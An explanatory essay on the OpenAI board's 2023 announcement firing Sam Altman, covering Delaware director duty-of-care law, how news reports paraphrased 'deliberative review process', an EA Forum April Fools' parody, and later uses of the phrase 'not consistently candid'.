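The best-known warning to directors who decide too casually is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. In September 1980 he chose a sale price of $55 a share, largely by himself, and took it to a buyer. He then called his directors to a Saturday meeting without telling most of them what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes and gave them no documents in time to study them, and they approved the sale after about two hours. He signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera. Neither he nor any other director had read it.

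The court found the directors grossly negligent and ordered judgment against them. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a law review note on the case, describes them as personally liable. Delaware courts normally presume that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and a challenger must rebut that presumption. The Trans Union directors lost this protection because they had not informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available" before voting.

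The judges also wrote that directors considering a merger must act "in an informed and deliberate manner". OpenAI's wording sounds a little like this, but that doesn't show that anyone had the case in mind.

### Whether this law covers OpenAI's nonprofit

Delaware corporation law applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, with some qualifications. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) confirms that the nonprofit is a Delaware organisation and quotes its purposes from its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) extends most of the state's corporation law to companies without shareholders. It lists section 141, on boards of directors, among the provisions that cover such companies by their own terms.

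Foley & Lardner also quoted *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court case about control of a family's charitable foundation, as confirming that courts measure the duties of nonprofit directors by for-profit standards. In the quoted sentence, the court was noting a point the plaintiffs had agreed to, though it then reasoned from that point, citing *Van Gorkom*. The legal scholars Mead and Pollack write that courts generally apply corporate principles to nonprofits, but that scholars and courts have long debated what duties nonprofit directors owe and how far judges should defer to them.

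*Oberly* is fairly favorable to a charity's directors. The judges wrote that courts may not "second-guess the wisdom" of a decision by the people who run a charity if it is valid on its face. They added that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets.

No court has applied these standards to the firing of Altman. The prior board would compare well with Trans Union's in some respects, because the OpenAI directors had talked for weeks and had a 52-page memo. The *Van Gorkom* judges did not require an outside valuation, and remarked that insiders are often better placed to gather information. By that logic, a board could review its own chief executive without hiring an investigator.

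A lawyer for the independent directors could add that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from company officers. The court noted that earlier cases had counted even officers' informal investigations as reports. The accusations against Altman came from OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief technology officer.

But the court wanted "good faith, not blind, reliance", and it criticised the Trans Union directors for failing to ask obvious questions. The company's finance chief was at the meeting and had studied a possible buyout, yet nobody asked to see his study or asked how he had done it. If none of OpenAI's directors asked Kwon what advice he had given on GPT-4 Turbo, that would be a similar lapse. The court also judged the Trans Union decision on the information reasonably available when the board made it, so OpenAI's directors could not have defended themselves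 with evidence that emerged later.

The comparison is limited because Trans Union's directors were selling the whole company. A court might expect less preparation for the smaller step of dismissing an executive whom the bylaws let the board remove without cause. The court's definition of an informed decision also does not require a hearing for the person affected. The duty of care therefore requires more than the narrow reading of the phrase, since careful discussion of unchecked claims may not be enough, but less than the broad reading.

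Lawyers who examined the firing early on disagreed about the board. Foley & Lardner doubted that the directors had properly considered the relevant information, citing the surprise dismissal, the exclusion of Brockman, the two interim chief executives in quick succession and the apparent disregard for a pending sale of employees' shares. Most of these points concern how the board carried out the firing, not the evidence behind it. Aprill and colleagues were more sympathetic. They argued that if the directors were worried about their growing inability to supervise Altman, they were "acting responsibly" by assessing whether he was serving the nonprofit's purposes. This argument supports the directors' reasons for acting but leaves open how good their evidence was.

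### How news reports changed the claim

Some reporters, needing to shorten the board's sentence, paraphrased it in ways that favoured the broad reading. The Associated Press story by O'Brien, published the morning after the firing, said OpenAI had pushed Altman out "after a review found" that he had not been consistently candid. This omits "deliberative" and "by the board", so a reader could easily picture a separate inquiry with its own findings, although the board members who fired Altman had conducted the review themselves. The paraphrase is a loss of detail more than an error, because the grammar of the board's sentence allows it.

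Other outlets attributed the review to the board. Good Morning America's *Sam Altman steps down from role as CEO of OpenAI* described "a review process undertaken by the company's board of directors", and then quoted the original in full. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman steps down* referred to "a review process by the board". Both paraphrases drop "deliberative", the word that most favours the narrow reading. The trade site Unlock Blockchain attributed the decision to "a thorough review process", although the directors had not called it thorough.

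The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle misquoted the phrase as "deliberate review process" in a subheading of *Sam Altman* (2023), directly above a paragraph that quoted the board's sentence correctly. Hi-Network made the same error, also with the correct text just below.

"Deliberative" means involving discussion, while "deliberate" can mean intentional or unhurried. The difference matters a little here because Sutskever later testified that the process was "rushed", which contradicts the claim that the review was unhurried but not the claim that it involved discussion. Both misquotations are probably slips. The next paragraph of the announcement also uses the words "deliberately structured" to describe OpenAI itself.

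Fan and Nguyen change the wording more subtly in a Harvard law journal, quoting OpenAI as stating that "it conducted 'a deliberative review process'". In the original, the word "conducted" does not appear, and Altman's departure "follows" a process that belongs to the board, not the company. The nested quotation marks suggest that Fan and Nguyen took the sentence from someone else's summary. "Conducted" makes the review sound like an organised exercise with a beginning and an end, an impression the directors may or may not have intended.

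### The asteroid parody

The phrase appeared almost five months later in an April Fools' joke about Open Asteroid Impact, a fictional startup that proposed to steer asteroids into the Earth to mine them, in the name of safety. Its creator, Linch Zhang, later explained that the website satirised OpenAI, its competitors and corporate approaches to safety in general. The targets included "high-minded corporate language" about benefiting humanity and OpenAI's unusual structure.

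The *April Fools’ Day* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists the launch of the spoof company at 8:14 AM on 1 April 2024. At 12:51 PM the same day, Patrick Hoang posted "Open Asteroid Impact announces leadership transition", in which the board removes Zhang and makes Hoang interim chief executive.

Hoang kept the original's headline, most of its paragraphs and many whole sentences, including the hope of "a seamless transition". The jokes are in the substitutions:

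| OpenAI's announcement | The parody |
|---|---|
| Murati has been on the leadership team "for five years" | Hoang has been on it "for four hours" |
| The board cites her "long tenure" | The board cites his "short tenure" |
| Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" | Zhang "was an outright liar with the board" |
| Most of the board "is independent", and the independent directors "do not hold equity" | Most of the board "is dependent", and the dependent directors "totally hold equity" |
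| OpenAI restructured to raise capital | The company restructured to raise capital from SpaceX and Lockheed Martin |

The sharpest change is "outright liar", which replaces a careful understatement with the accusation many people thought it implied. Hoang kept the rest of that stiff official sentence. The lines on tenure and equity parody the reassurances companies offer when they change leaders. Hoang also dropped the board's thanks to the departing chief executive.

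Hoang left "a deliberative review process by the board" unchanged. The phrase is funny in the parody because the company was less than five hours old, so its board had little time to deliberate. Hoang may have intended that, or he may have copied the words along with everything else he had no joke for. Either way, the parody is better evidence that the announcement sounded pompous than that people doubted the review had taken place.

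Few people seem to have noticed Hoang's post. The forum page shows 18 points and no comments for it, compared with 287 points for the launch of the spoof company.

The phrase did not become a wider meme either. Know Your Meme's *Firing of Sam Altman from OpenAI* collects jokes about OpenAI's governance structure, Nadella's eventful weekend and people staying up all night to follow the news, but none that use "deliberative review process". The page was last updated on 22 November 2023, five days after the firing, so it does not include any later jokes. Still, Hoang's seems to be the only joke based on the full sentence.

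### "Not consistently candid"

People reused the other half of the board's sentence, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", much more widely, at first to joke about the directors. On 20 November 2023 an X user, Scott Stevenson, suggested the phrase meant that Altman had failed to warn D'Angelo about a product that would compete with his own. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe, and OpenAI had just launched customisable chatbots. Know Your Meme records more than 500,000 views for the post.

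Gary Marcus, an academic and entrepreneur who writes about AI, used the phrase against Altman within weeks. He wrote that Altman had debunked the theory about Poe, and argued for what he called a "really dopey" alternative, that the board had told the truth about Altman's candour.

Marcus's main example was Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. When a senator asked about his stake in OpenAI, Altman said he had no equity. Marcus pointed out that Altman owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI. He called the answer "only half the truth" and added the hashtag "#notconsistentlycandid". OpenAI described the indirect stake as a small investment, while Marcus guessed it was worth tens of millions of dollars.

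The Senate example fits the board's wording well, because an answer can be literally true and still omit something the listener would want to know. But the board's complaint was about what Altman told the board, not what he told senators.

Marcus also pointed to the settlement, in which Altman gave up his board seat, accepted an investigation and let D'Angelo stay on as a director. Marcus thought Altman was unlikely to have agreed to this if the board had no legitimate complaint. This argument is weaker, since someone who badly wants his job back may concede a lot to people he thinks are wrong.

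By May 2024, journalists could use the phrase as shorthand. In the Gizmodo article *Sam Altman’s ‘Inconsistent Candor’ Is Showing*, Zeff wrote that the board had indirectly called Altman a liar without saying what he had lied about, and that artists and former employees were again questioning whether OpenAI could be trusted. The actress Scarlett Johansson had said that Altman asked to use her voice for a ChatGPT voice bot, and that she suspected the company of blending in part of it after she refused. Fortune reported that OpenAI disputed this but agreed to pause the voice. Jan Leike, a former senior safety researcher at the company, had also made damaging accusations.

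Critics could apply "not consistently candid" to each new dispute about Altman, whether or not it resembled the directors' original complaint. "Deliberative review process" was much less useful to them because it described what four directors had done in the autumn of 2023, and three of the four had since left the board.
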